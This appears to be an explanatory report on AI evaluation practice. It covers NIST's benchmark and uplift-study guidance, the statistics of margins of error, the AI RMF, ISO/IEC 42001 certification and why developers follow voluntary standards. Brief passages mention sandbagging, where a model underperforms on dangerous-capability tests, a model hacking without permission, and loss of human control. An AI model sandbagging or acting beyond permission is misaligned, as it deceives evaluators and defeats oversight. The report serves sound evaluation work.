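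Suppose a developer uses a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about computer security to test whether its model could break into a company's network, and the model answers 90 per cent correctly. The score may be a good measure of what the model knows about security, but an attacker has to find a weakness, try something, notice that it failed and try something else. A model could do well on the questions and badly at the attack. The test would then have low validity for this purpose, meaning that the score does not support the conclusion the developer wants to draw, however many times the questions are repeated.

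According to Smith, the draft advises that automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with verifiable answers that stay the same over time, and less well for tasks that are subjective, change or involve people. The draft concentrates on what models can do, so a developer may need a different test to find out whether a model that can hack into a network would do so without permission. NIST similarly notes in its overview of AI testing that safety, privacy, robustness and other characteristics each need their own set of measurements.

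To run a test, the tester has to choose the wording of the prompts, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts and the scoring method. Tests of agents involve more choices. The Box Commons' comment discusses how the draft treats scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools), budgets and stopping conditions.

Good practice at this stage should prevent a poor test set-up from making a model look less capable than it is. If a hacking task takes about 50 steps and the tester stops the model after 20, it will fail however skilled it is. A second developer that allows 100 steps may report a much higher score for a model that is no better. Readers can discover this only if both developers publish their step limits.

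Scoring can distort results too. Many testers use a second language model to mark the answers. The AI Security Institute cites studies in which these graders gave higher marks to models from their own family and sometimes preferred longer answers. Replacing the grader could therefore change which of two models ranks higher. The institute recommends checking how reliable a grader is for the particular task, and it has proposed a statistical method that estimates the grader's biases and the models' performance together.

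In the last stage, the tester analyses the results, works out how uncertain the score is, and publishes enough detail for others to interpret it. Developers' reports vary widely in how much of this they include. This stage is meant to prevent people from mistaking chance for a real difference. If one model scores 75 per cent and another 77, a buyer might choose the second even though a different set of equally good questions would have put the first ahead.

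### One score with two margins of error

The right margin of error depends on what the score is supposed to describe. NIST explained this in AI 800-3, a statistical report published in February 2026. The report, summarised in NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions from which they were drawn.

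An invented case shows how much this matters. A benchmark has 200 questions, and a tester puts each of them to a model ten times. The model always gets 140 of the questions right and always gets 40 wrong. It answers the other 20 correctly half the time, as if by tossing a coin. Its accuracy is

(140 × 1 + 40 × 0 + 20 × 0.5) / 200 = 150 / 200 = 75 per cent.

This is the best estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy, but the two have very different standard errors, which measure how far the estimate would typically vary if the tester repeated the exercise.

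For benchmark accuracy, repeating the exercise means asking the same 200 questions again. The 140 easy questions and the 40 hard ones would give the same results, so all the uncertainty comes from the other 20. A single answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and averaging ten answers reduces this to 0.025. The variances of the 20 questions add up to 20 × 0.025 = 0.5. Overall accuracy is the sum of the question scores divided by 200, so its variance is 0.5 divided by 200², or 0.0000125. The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.35 percentage points.

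For generalised accuracy, repeating the exercise means drawing 200 new questions. A new set might happen to contain 130 questions that the model always gets right, or 150. What matters now is how much the scores differ from one question to the next. The always-right questions score 1, which is 0.25 away from the average of 0.75. The coin-toss questions score about 0.5 and are also 0.25 away, while the always-wrong questions are 0.75 away. The average squared distance is

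(140 × 0.25² + 40 × 0.75² + 20 × 0.25²) / 200 = 0.1625.

The ten-run averages of the 20 coin-toss questions also vary around a half, which adds 20 × 0.025 / 200 = 0.0025 to the variance, for a total of 0.165. With 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.165 / 200) = 0.0287, or about 2.9 percentage points. This is eight times the standard error for the fixed set.

The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about 74.3 to 75.7 per cent for the 200 questions, and from about 69 to 81 per cent for the population. The narrow interval would suit a company that had listed the 200 requests its customers make and cared only about those. A developer that says its model "can answer graduate-level science questions" should use the wide interval, because that claim is about the population.

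Running the test more often helps much more with one margin than with the other:

| Runs per question | Standard error, same 200 questions | Standard error, wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 0.35 points | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 0.11 points | 2.9 points |

To shrink the population figure by half, the tester would need about 800 questions rather than more runs of the same 200.

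A tester could easily get both figures wrong by treating the 2,000 answers as independent observations. The calculation would then be √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,000), or about 1 point, which is nearly three times the correct figure for the fixed set and about a third of the correct figure for the population.

A reader can't correct the mistake from the headline score either. A second model with a 75 per cent chance of answering each of the 200 questions correctly would also be expected to score 75 per cent over ten runs, but every question would be equally hard for it, and both of its standard errors would be about 1 point. A reader needs to know how the model did on each question to tell the two cases apart.

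The distinction also affects comparisons between models. NIST found pairs of models whose benchmark accuracy appeared to differ significantly but whose generalised accuracy did not. If two models scored 75 and 77 per cent with standard errors of 0.35 points each, the gap would be about four times its standard error. A tester could be fairly certain that the second model did better on these questions, but not that it would do better on new ones. To judge that, the tester should compare the models question by question, because many of the same questions are probably hard for both.

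Even the wide interval assumes that the 200 questions are a random sample from some population, but benchmark authors rarely draw one. If they picked questions that earlier models got wrong, the result applies only to questions picked in the same way. The interval also does not account for mistakes in the answer key or for a model that saw the questions during training, and it does not show whether a multiple-choice test is a valid measure of hacking ability.

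### What a mixed model adds

The calculation above uses only averages. AI 800-3 compares this approach with a generalised linear mixed model, a technique NIST describes as established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators.

The most important part of the technique here is the "random effect", which Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains with an example from defence testing. A system may perform slightly better on some days than on others. If analysts treat the test days as a sample from a wider range of possible days, they can account for this variation and still generalise beyond the few days of the test. In an AI benchmark, they can treat the questions as a sample in the same way.

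A simple version of the model looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. If ability and difficulty are equal, the right-hand side is 0 and p is 50 per cent. If ability exceeds difficulty by 2, p is about 88 per cent. The logarithm keeps p between 0 and 1 for any ability and difficulty. The analyst assumes that the difficulties follow some distribution, often a bell curve, and estimates its width from the data. Generalised accuracy is then the average of p over that distribution, not just over the questions in the benchmark.

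NIST tested the technique on simulated data and on results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard, Global-MMLU Lite and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When the statistical model suited the data, its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from the simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. This extra precision depends on extra assumptions. If they are wrong, the interval may be too narrow, and a reader who sees only the interval will not know. NIST accepts that the technique assumes more, but adds that it gives analysts some ways to check those assumptions.

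Testers can also use the technique to learn about the benchmark itself. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels, which ranged from undergraduate to expert level, were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different things are hard for people and models, or the labels were inaccurate. Either way, a developer shouldn't claim "expert-level" ability just because its model answers questions with that label.

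Equal average scores can also reflect very different behaviour. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83 per cent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models tended to get each table problem consistently right or consistently wrong, but were more likely to answer the same logic problem correctly once and wrongly the next time. Inconsistent answers may be harder to guard against for a company that plans to ask a model each question only once, because a model that succeeds in a trial may later fail on the same question.

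None of these statistical methods was new. The talk *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* points out that generalised linear models have existed for 51 years. It calls a 2024 Anthropic paper on adding error bars to AI tests correct but short-sighted, because simple standard errors make poor use of the data. The Anthropic paper also matters for judging NIST's influence, because it means a leading developer had published advice on reporting uncertainty more than a year before NIST released its two documents. A company that started reporting uncertainty intervals in 2026 might have learned to do so from Anthropic or from NIST.

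### Measuring how much AI helps people

Benchmarks test a model on its own, but many of the dangers that worry governments involve a person using the model. In late November, NIST opened for comment SP 2400-801, a draft on best practices for evaluating "uplift". FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains uplift as the help that a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. Comments on the draft are due by 22 February 2027.

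The usual way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, like those that test new medicines. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work on such studies and found methodological problems at every stage, from planning to the use of the results.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model helps beginners carry out laboratory work. For safety, they choose a harmless procedure that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. They randomly assign 100 volunteers to two groups of 50. Both groups can search the internet, but only one can use the model. In the group with the model, 20 people complete the procedure, compared with 10 in the other group. The success rates are 40 and 20 per cent, so the uplift is 20 percentage points. Because the assignment was random, the researchers can attribute the difference to the model unless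 luck or a flaw in the study produced it.

In a study of this size, there is a serious possibility that the difference is due to chance. The standard error of the difference is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 9 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 2 to 38 points. The success rate was twice as high with AI, but the data are also consistent with a very small effect. Halving the margin of error would take about 400 volunteers, each of whom may need days of supervised laboratory time.

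The choice of comparison group changes what the result means. If the comparison group had no internet access, the study would measure the combined benefit of the model and the internet, which would exaggerate the danger of releasing the model, because people already have search engines. If the comparison group had last year's model, the study would measure only the improvement since then. A developer could release a series of models that each showed little uplift over the one before, while the total uplift grew large.

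Researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure. They could ask volunteers for a written plan and have experts mark it, which is cheaper and safer than laboratory work. But some people who can write a good plan with a model's help will fail when they have to handle the equipment. The experts should not know which volunteers had access to the model, since they might mark more generously if they expected it to help.

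Other errors can bias the result in either direction. Volunteers in the comparison group may secretly use a chatbot at home, which makes the uplift look smaller. Those with access to the model may barely use it or may not know how to ask it good questions, so the result reflects their inexperience as much as the model's ability. If the model refuses some requests, the result applies to the product with its safeguards on and may understate the help available to someone who gets around them. Student volunteers may also differ from a determined criminal who has money and months to work.

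In AI trials, a company can also update its model partway through, so the last volunteers may use a different system from the first. Medical trials mostly avoid this problem. The solutions that Paskov and colleagues document include versioned infrastructure, which records exactly which system people used and can hold it constant, and a shared library of standard tasks. At present, two studies may report different amounts of uplift simply because their tasks differed in difficulty.

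Testers sometimes use a benchmark as a cheaper substitute for a study with human participants. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISSI, partly to study how much a model could help a beginner. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, and FedScoop reports that the best of them answered about 67 per cent of the questions correctly. This score measures how much correct information a model can supply, but not how much of it a beginner could have found without the model or could put to use, because the benchmark has no human participants and therefore no comparison group.

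### Whether guidance can come before the science

One objection to this work is that the science of AI evaluation is too immature to standardise. NIST has warned against writing standards ahead of the science, and it acknowledges in its announcement of AI 800-2 that consistent evaluation practices are "only beginning to emerge". If NIST recommends a method that turns out to be poor, people may keep using it because of NIST's reputation. Buyers may also stop asking questions when a supplier says it has followed NIST's guidance. In an article on TEVV-Athlon, another NIST draft on evaluation, Corporate Compliance Insights warns that a passing score can give an organisation the wrong kind of confidence. It advises companies to ask whether they learned what they needed to know from the evaluation about the system in its intended use.

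The usual reply is that shared reporting standards help a science mature. In medicine, for example, many journals ask researchers who publish clinical trials to follow a checklist called CONSORT, which covers details such as how they assigned patients to groups and how many patients dropped out. The checklist gives other researchers the information they need to judge a trial and combine its results with those of other trials, without telling doctors which treatment to test.

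The strength of the objection depends on what the guidance requires. Testers do not need a mature science to state the purpose of a test, the number of runs or the limits they placed on an agent. They can also publish the result for each question without knowing which statistical method will prove best. In the invented case above, anyone with those results could calculate both standard errors and recalculate them later with a better method. Choosing the right benchmark for dangerous hacking ability, or the score that should delay a release, requires much more knowledge, and a guideline that fixed either today would probably be wrong.

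AI 800-3 provides some evidence for the reply. NIST discovered the weakness of the GPQA-Diamond difficulty labels because it had question-by-question results for 22 models, and average scores alone would have hidden it. But NIST's researchers ran that evaluation themselves, so the example shows that detailed results can reveal such problems, not that developers will publish them or that other researchers will use them.

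Full reporting also has drawbacks. If a tester publishes the questions, later models may learn them in training, and the benchmark will then stop measuring anything useful. Scale's head of policy gave this as a reason for keeping DualChem's data private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation programme, which also relies on exclusive data. One compromise is to publish the score for each numbered question while keeping the questions secret. Outsiders could then check the statistics, but they would have to trust the tester, or an independent reviewer with access, on whether the questions were any good. Disclosure is a more serious problem for uplift studies, because a full description of a task that resembles weapons work could help someone dangerous.

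For now, there is a good case for detailed guidance on reporting but a weak one for fixed tests or pass marks. It is also better to publish this guidance first as a NIST guideline than as a consensus standard, because NIST can correct a guideline on its own. That advantage depends on NIST revising its guidance quickly, but AI 800-1 was still a draft more than a year after its second version.

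## Risk-management frameworks and management-system standards

AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 help testers run benchmarks and report the scores. Someone must also decide which dangers to test for and whether a bad result should stop a release. NIST's AI RMF and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 both cover these decisions, but they leave the hardest decision, how much risk to accept, to the company itself.

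### What NIST means by risk and trustworthiness

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, but gives no formula for combining them. Many analysts multiply the two, so that a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million counts the same as a 10 per cent chance of losing $100,000. This works well enough for losses that happen often and can be priced, but much less well for a disaster that has never happened, because nobody has good figures to multiply.

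The consequences can fall on individuals, communities, organisations, society or the environment, and NIST accepts that many of them are hard to measure. Experts have not agreed on how to measure them. A risk measured in the laboratory may look different in real use, and a company that builds on another developer's model may not know how that developer tested it. NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is either high or low.

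NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes controlling harmful bias. For example, a doctors' surgery might use a tool that reads patients' messages and marks the ones a doctor should see that day. The tool is valid if it marks the messages that are urgent, and reliable if it keeps doing so without failing. It is secure if a patient can't jump the queue by adding an instruction to the message. Explainability means staff can find out how the tool reached its decision, and interpretability means they understand what the mark means they should do.

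NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, because a tool that misses heart attacks isn't useful even if it is private and transparent. The characteristics can also conflict. Removing personal details from the messages protects patients' privacy, but it may also remove an age that makes chest pain more alarming. NIST says that analysts can measure such trade-offs but can't resolve them by measurement, because the right balance depends on the values at stake.

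### Four functions and 72 outcomes

The core of the framework divides the work into four functions, which NIST breaks down into categories and then into subcategories.

| Function | What the company does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and training | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
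| Measure | Tests and monitors the system for those risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about them, including whether to release the system | 4 | 13 |

The category Govern 2, for example, covers accountability. Under its subcategory Govern 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. NIST words nearly every subcategory as a result, without specifying how to achieve it. Govern 1.6 calls for a way to inventory AI systems, which could be a spreadsheet at a start-up and an expensive database at a bank. A companion website, the Playbook, suggests actions for each subcategory.

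NIST expects most users to set up Govern first and then move to Map, but it lets them take the functions in any order. They may also select only some of the subcategories, and NIST says the actions are not a checklist. A company that says it "uses the AI RMF" may therefore have worked through all 72 subcategories or only half a dozen.

### From one subcategory to a release decision

Measure 2.5 reads: "The AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be valid and reliable." It also calls for the company to document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which it developed the system. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on this function, lists 15 suggested actions for this subcategory, which the company behind the surgery tool could use to build a test plan.

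The company would first define the conditions under which it will validate the tool, such as typed messages in English from adult patients. Then it would check that the test measures urgency itself. It could cheaply label a message as urgent if the patient went to hospital within two days, but that would miss seriously ill people who stayed at home. It might instead have three doctors read each message and take the majority view. To learn whether the results hold elsewhere, it would collect messages from surgeries that supplied no training data.

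The company would also run each message several times to check whether the tool's answers are consistent. Researchers at Princeton University argued similarly in their comments on AI 800-2 that accuracy is a necessary but insufficient objective for an evaluation. A company that needed more help with its plan could use the TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for building custom evaluations.

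Suppose the tool marks 380 of 400 urgent messages, or 95 per cent. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400), about 1.1 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 93 to 97 per cent. At one surgery, where many patients write in a second language, the tool marks 42 of 50 urgent messages, or 84 per cent, with an interval from about 74 to 94 per cent. The company should record this as a limit on where the tool works.

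The company now has good evidence but still has to decide whether to release the tool. A surgery that receives 20 urgent messages a day can expect the tool to miss about one of them. Manage 1.1 calls for the company to decide whether to proceed, and Measure 2.6 calls for it to show that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, which it sets itself under Map 1.5. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and leaves precise thresholds to human judgement. NIST says companies should follow any limits that laws or professional rules already set, and otherwise choose a "reasonable" tolerance.

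Companies could all follow the framework conscientiously and still use different tests to decide whether to release the tool. One might require it to catch 90 per cent of urgent messages, and release it. A rival with identical results might require 98 per cent and hold it back. Another might find that receptionists miss two urgent messages a day without the tool, and release it because it is safer than what surgeries do now.

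A company could even choose the threshold after seeing the test score, since NIST does not fix the order of the functions. Dated records would show this to an auditor, but the framework does not require the company to hire one or publish the records.

NIST comes closest to a fixed limit in its discussion of unacceptable risk. It says that if severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the company can manage the risk. But the company decides whether its own system meets those conditions. NIST also concedes that a risk-management framework may not be readily applicable where people have not yet worked out how to specify a risk tolerance. That fairly describes the most advanced models, since there is no settled view on, for instance, how much help with a biological weapon would be too much.

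### What NIST's profiles and drafts add

The framework covers every kind of AI, and NIST uses profiles to apply it to particular technologies or sectors. In the Generative AI Profile, NIST (2024) identified 12 risks that are unique to generative AI or made worse by it. They include confident false statements, help with chemical or biological weapons, abusive content, leaks of private data and the copying of protected work. According to Dhiman, the profile proposes more than 200 actions.

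Each action in the profile has a number that ties it to a subcategory of the AI RMF. Under Measure 2.3, myctrl.tools, a website that catalogues such documents, lists actions to check claims about a model's capabilities with empirically validated methods and to share test results before release. The profile also includes testing for weapons advice, which a developer that had read only the AI RMF might not have considered, but it does not specify which results should prevent a release.

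AI 800-1, which was still a draft in March 2026, has a smaller audience. NIST wrote it for developers of powerful foundation models, the general models on which other products depend, and it concerns people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. It advises developers to estimate the risk of misuse before they build a model, protect its parameters from theft, test it before release and look for misuse afterwards. Deliberate misuse changes what counts as good evidence. The surgery tool's typical error rate is informative because most patients are not trying to defeat it, but a safeguard that stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests may give little protection against someone prepared to try 500 times.

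NIST's Cyber AI Profile builds on a different document, the Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations already used before they bought any AI. NIST released a preliminary draft of the profile on 16 December 2025. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) explains that the draft addresses three problems: securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and resisting attackers who use AI. The third problem affects even organisations that never build a model, such as a hospital.

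The draft also ranks outcomes by priority, which the AI RMF does not. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes three levels, from high to foundational, that help an organisation choose where to begin. Crowell & Moring expects that regulators and plaintiffs may treat the profile as a benchmark for reasonable care, but the law firm sells compliance advice, which gives it some interest in saying so. National Law Review reported that NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned to issue an initial public draft next. NIST is also writing "control overlays", which adapt its detailed catalogue of security controls to uses such as AI agents.

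A planned profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water services, was at an earlier stage. NIST released a concept note for it on 7 April 2026, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The profile is meant to point operators to specific practices to consider when they use AI. Most operators buy AI from others, and they are responsible for equipment that can injure people if it fails, so advice written for software companies doesn't fit them well. The concept note only proposes the work, so operators have nothing to apply yet.

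CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 as a programme of work, not a profile. NIST set out three parts: supporting industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, fostering open-source protocols that connect agents to other systems, and researching agents' security and identity. It also planned listening sessions with particular sectors about what keeps them from adopting agents.

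The work on protocols could give developers an incentive that the AI RMF lacks, because an agent that doesn't use the common protocol may be unable to book a flight or read a calendar. Developers would then adopt the protocol without government pressure, as happened with Wi-Fi. Adoption would improve safety only if the protocol itself contained safety features, such as a way for a website to check who authorised an agent, and it would not ensure that developers tested their agents well.

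In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary incident guidance for frontier developers, ExecutiveGov reported. It applies to the period before release, which guidance for customers and operators mostly leaves out.

### What frontier developers needed that the framework lacked

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a more demanding profile. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) keeps NIST's functions and numbering but is written mainly for developers of the largest models. Its additions indicate what those developers would not find in NIST's original.

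Barrett and colleagues were much more specific than the AI RMF about the harms to look for. Under Map 5.1 of the AI RMF, a company estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified. Under the same heading, Barrett and colleagues list weapons-related misuse, manipulation of people, simultaneous failures across products that share a model, and loss of human control over a system. Their Version 1.1 also expanded the discussion of "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test of dangerous abilities than it could. Sandbagging undermines a test plan like the one for the surgery tool, because the company would have trusted the score.

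NIST's Manage 1.1 already covers development as well as deployment, but Barrett and colleagues add more specific timing: they tell developers to make a go or no-go decision before each major stage or investment. This matters because a very capable model may be dangerous before release, for example if someone steals it. Barrett and colleagues also recommend scaling models up in increments and releasing them in stages, so that developers can learn from a smaller step before taking a larger one.

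Another addition specifies who should do each task when several companies are involved. NIST says that everyone involved shares responsibility. Barrett and colleagues assign each task to the organisations that have the information and ability to do it, or substantially more of both than others do. For example, a surgery can check whether the messaging tool suits its patients, but only the developer of the underlying model can examine how it trained that model.

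The Berkeley profile also sets high-priority steps as minimum expectations for anyone who uses it, including adversarial testing and tracking risks that nobody can yet measure. A developer that skips them cannot honestly claim to follow the profile, whereas users of the AI RMF may choose which of its suggestions to follow.

Progress on thresholds is smaller. Barrett and colleagues tell developers to set limits that prevent unacceptable risks, and quote NIST's sentence about stopping work when catastrophic risks are present. Developers still have to decide which test result would make them stop. The profile also has no official standing, and its influence depends on developers choosing it over NIST's own, less demanding documents.

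### The revision the White House ordered

NIST always intended to update the AI RMF, and in 2023 it promised a formal review by 2028. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 brought the work forward and gave it a political purpose by directing NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In August 2026, NIST's *Executive Summary*, the introduction to the online edition, still carried a notice that a revision was in progress. NIST appears not to have published it by late November, 16 months after the instruction. NIST is to update the Playbook after it finishes the framework.

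The instruction does not match the document very well. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in version 1.0. The closest it comes to climate is Measure 2.12, on the environmental effects of training and running models. Misinformation comes up in the separate Generative AI Profile, as part of a risk NIST calls "information integrity", but NIST's description of the order mentions only the main framework.

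Diversity is different because it has its own category, Govern 3, which prioritizes diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risk. Deleting the first subcategory, on diverse teams, would change the advice on staffing but not the tests. The second subcategory is about defining people's roles in overseeing AI systems, which has little to do with diversity. If NIST cut the whole category, it would have to move the advice on oversight roles elsewhere or lose it.

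The instruction could do more damage if NIST reads it broadly. The Playbook suggests breaking test results down by characteristics such as age, race, gender and region. A similar breakdown showed that the imaginary surgery tool works less well for people who write in a second language. If NIST removed such advice as a reference to equity, companies would be more likely to miss faults that an average hides. It is not yet clear how broadly NIST will read the instruction. Meanwhile, companies are using a framework that NIST has said it will change, and some state laws refer to the framework or its generative AI profile.

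### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and how certification works

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a formal standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. A company must meet the standard's requirements before it can claim to conform, whereas NIST offers outcomes to choose from.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security. The company decides which parts of its business the system covers, and its leaders adopt a policy and assign responsibilities. It assesses AI risks and plans how to treat them, provides trained staff and keeps records. It then carries out the plan, audits itself, has senior managers review the results and corrects any problems. This cycle, known as Plan-Do-Check-Act, repeats for as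 long as the company keeps the system.

An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives, on matters such as data quality and information for users. A company compares its own measures with this list and may leave out a control if it can justify the omission. If a system could seriously affect individuals or society, the company must also assess that impact, which may differ greatly from the risk to the company's profits.

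To get a certificate, the company hires an outside certification body. Auditors usually start with the documents, then interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether people follow the documents. Dhiman reports that a certificate typically lasts three years, with surveillance audits every year. To renew it, the company goes through another full audit.

At the company with the surgery tool, an auditor might ask for the procedure for validating new products, the doctors' labels, the test report and the name of the manager who approved the release. If the procedure required three doctors and the company had used one, the auditor should object. But the auditor would not normally run the 400 messages through the tool or decide whether missing one urgent message in 20 is acceptable. The standard has no pass mark for such a product. Dhiman writes, more generally, that the definition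 of unacceptable risk has to come from context, contract or law.

A company can therefore hold a certificate and follow its management procedures while its product is unsafe. The certificate may also cover only one department. A developer may release several models between annual audits without the auditors examining any of them.

Certification can still help. Many failures happen because nobody was responsible for a check or because staff stopped doing it when they were busy, and a yearly audit of the records should make this less common. Finding out whether it does so among AI developers requires evidence beyond the existence of certificates.

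### Replacing the model inside a product

Handling a model update shows the difference between the two documents more clearly. The surgery tool runs on another company's language model, and the supplier releases a new version. The company tests it on the same 400 urgent messages, and it marks 368 of them (92 per cent) as urgent, while the old version marked 95 per cent. The new version is cheaper to run.

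| | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Reassessing the risk | NIST recommends monitoring outside models and testing regularly | The company must reassess after a significant change |
| Designing the test | The Playbook has detailed suggestions on validity and reliability | The company follows its own procedure |
| Setting the pass mark | The company | The company |
| Keeping a record | Recommended | Required |
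| Outside check | None required | A certification body samples the records |
| If the company skips the test | No formal consequence | An auditor who notices can demand a correction, and the certificate is at risk |

NIST's guidance helps engineers more in designing a good test, while ISO/IEC 42001 gives outsiders more reason to believe that the company ran one. A company could sensibly use both, taking methods from NIST's Playbook for the procedures that its auditors later check.

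Neither document would stop the company from switching. If its threshold is 90 per cent, the new version passes, even though a surgery that receives 20 urgent messages a day, five days a week, would now miss about eight a week instead of five. The company might notice the decline and keep the old version, but that would be its own decision. A standard for this type of product could forbid an update that made the tool worse at catching urgent messages, but a standard for managing every kind of AI can hardly do so, because in other products a small loss of accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for lower cost or better privacy.

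### Too vague to bind, or flexible enough to last

Companies can follow the AI RMF and still make opposite decisions on the same evidence, so the framework may seem not to constrain anybody. A company that wanted to release the surgery tool could set a high risk tolerance, choose the subcategories it already satisfied and announce that it followed the framework, and the claim would be hard to disprove. For a frontier developer under pressure from competitors, the threshold is the part that would cost money, and NIST leaves it to the developer to set.

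NIST deliberately left the framework open, aiming for an "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" document that would suit any AI technology and any sector. A single error rate could not suit a surgery, a bank and a film recommendation service. Limits on particular techniques would also have become outdated. NIST finished the framework in January 2023, before most companies had used AI agents, yet an agent's developer can still apply Measure 2.5 without changing its wording. Barrett and colleagues could add sandbagging and loss of control under existing subcategories.

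This is a good defence of a general framework, but it doesn't show that the framework is enough. A document can stay applicable for years because it makes very few specific demands. The Berkeley profile found NIST's structure flexible enough to use for frontier models, but needed many pages to say what developers of such models should do with it.

The objection is also weaker for some parts of the framework than for others. NIST leaves the acceptable level of risk open, but it says fairly clearly that a company should write that level down, test the system in conditions like those of its intended use and record the limits of what it found. An auditor could check whether a company had done these things without deciding whether 95 per cent was good enough. A customer or a law could make them compulsory and require the company to set its threshold before the test, which would remove the easiest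 way to cheat. People with the authority and knowledge to choose the level in each field could then do so, such as a medical regulator for the surgery tool. No comparable body has set a level for frontier models, so developers set it in their own policies.

NIST wrote in 2023 that using the AI RMF alone would not create the accountability, culture or incentives that effective risk management requires. It also said it would work with others in the future to evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including whether AI systems became measurably more trustworthy.

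## Theories of why developers follow or ignore voluntary standards

The AI RMF does not by itself create incentives for developers to follow it, so these must come from elsewhere. Much of the theory about such incentives concerns pollution and employment law, because companies have been joining voluntary schemes and writing compliance policies in those areas for decades.

Suppose a guideline advises AI developers to pay outside experts to attack a model's safeguards before release. A developer that follows it spends money, delays the release and may learn of faults it then has to fix. If no law requires the testing, the developer needs some other reason to do it.

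### Five reasons to follow a guideline

A developer may want to test its safeguards properly but not know how. The guideline could explain how much access the experts need and how long to give them. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), which reviews research on voluntary environmental programmes, describes a school of thought on which firms mainly lack information about good practice and learn it from each other through professional networks. For this to work, the guideline must contain something the staff want to know but don't. At a workshop described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), practitioners took legal requirements seriously when they saw a benefit to users or developers, as with logging, but treated requirements as box-ticking if they seemed to exist only so that outsiders could check on them. If guidelines work by supplying know-how, the least experienced companies should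 change the most, even when nobody is checking, and NIST's methods should appear in internal test plans that the companies never publicised.

A standard can also help when every company gains from doing what the others do. For instance, outside experts could work faster if all developers gave them access through the same software interface. Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) calls these network standards. As with Wi-Fi, companies may need help to agree on one, but nobody has to police it afterwards. Adoption would probably start slowly, speed up as more companies joined, and then last.

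Agreeing to delay releases for testing is a harder problem. Each developer may prefer that all of them test rather than none, but would like it even better if its rivals tested while it released early. Cihon compares this kind of situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting whatever the other does. He calls standards that address it "enforced standards" because they need a reward or penalty from outside.

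Buyers can reward developers for following a standard. A hospital choosing between two models can't see how well each developer tested its safeguards, but it can choose the one certified by a recognised scheme. Companies do pay for this kind of certification. Cihon reports that certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, can cost more than $100,000 per site, and that there were over 360,000 certificates in 2017. Some of that demand comes from large customers, such as American carmakers, which require many of their suppliers to adopt the standard.

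Certification works as a signal if buyers care about safeguards, can easily see who is certified, and trust that a careless developer would find the certificate hard or expensive to get. Certified developers should then win more contracts or charge higher prices, and adoption should be highest among developers with demanding customers. But if only developers who were already careful apply, the certificate helps a buyer such as a hospital find them without changing how any developer behaves.

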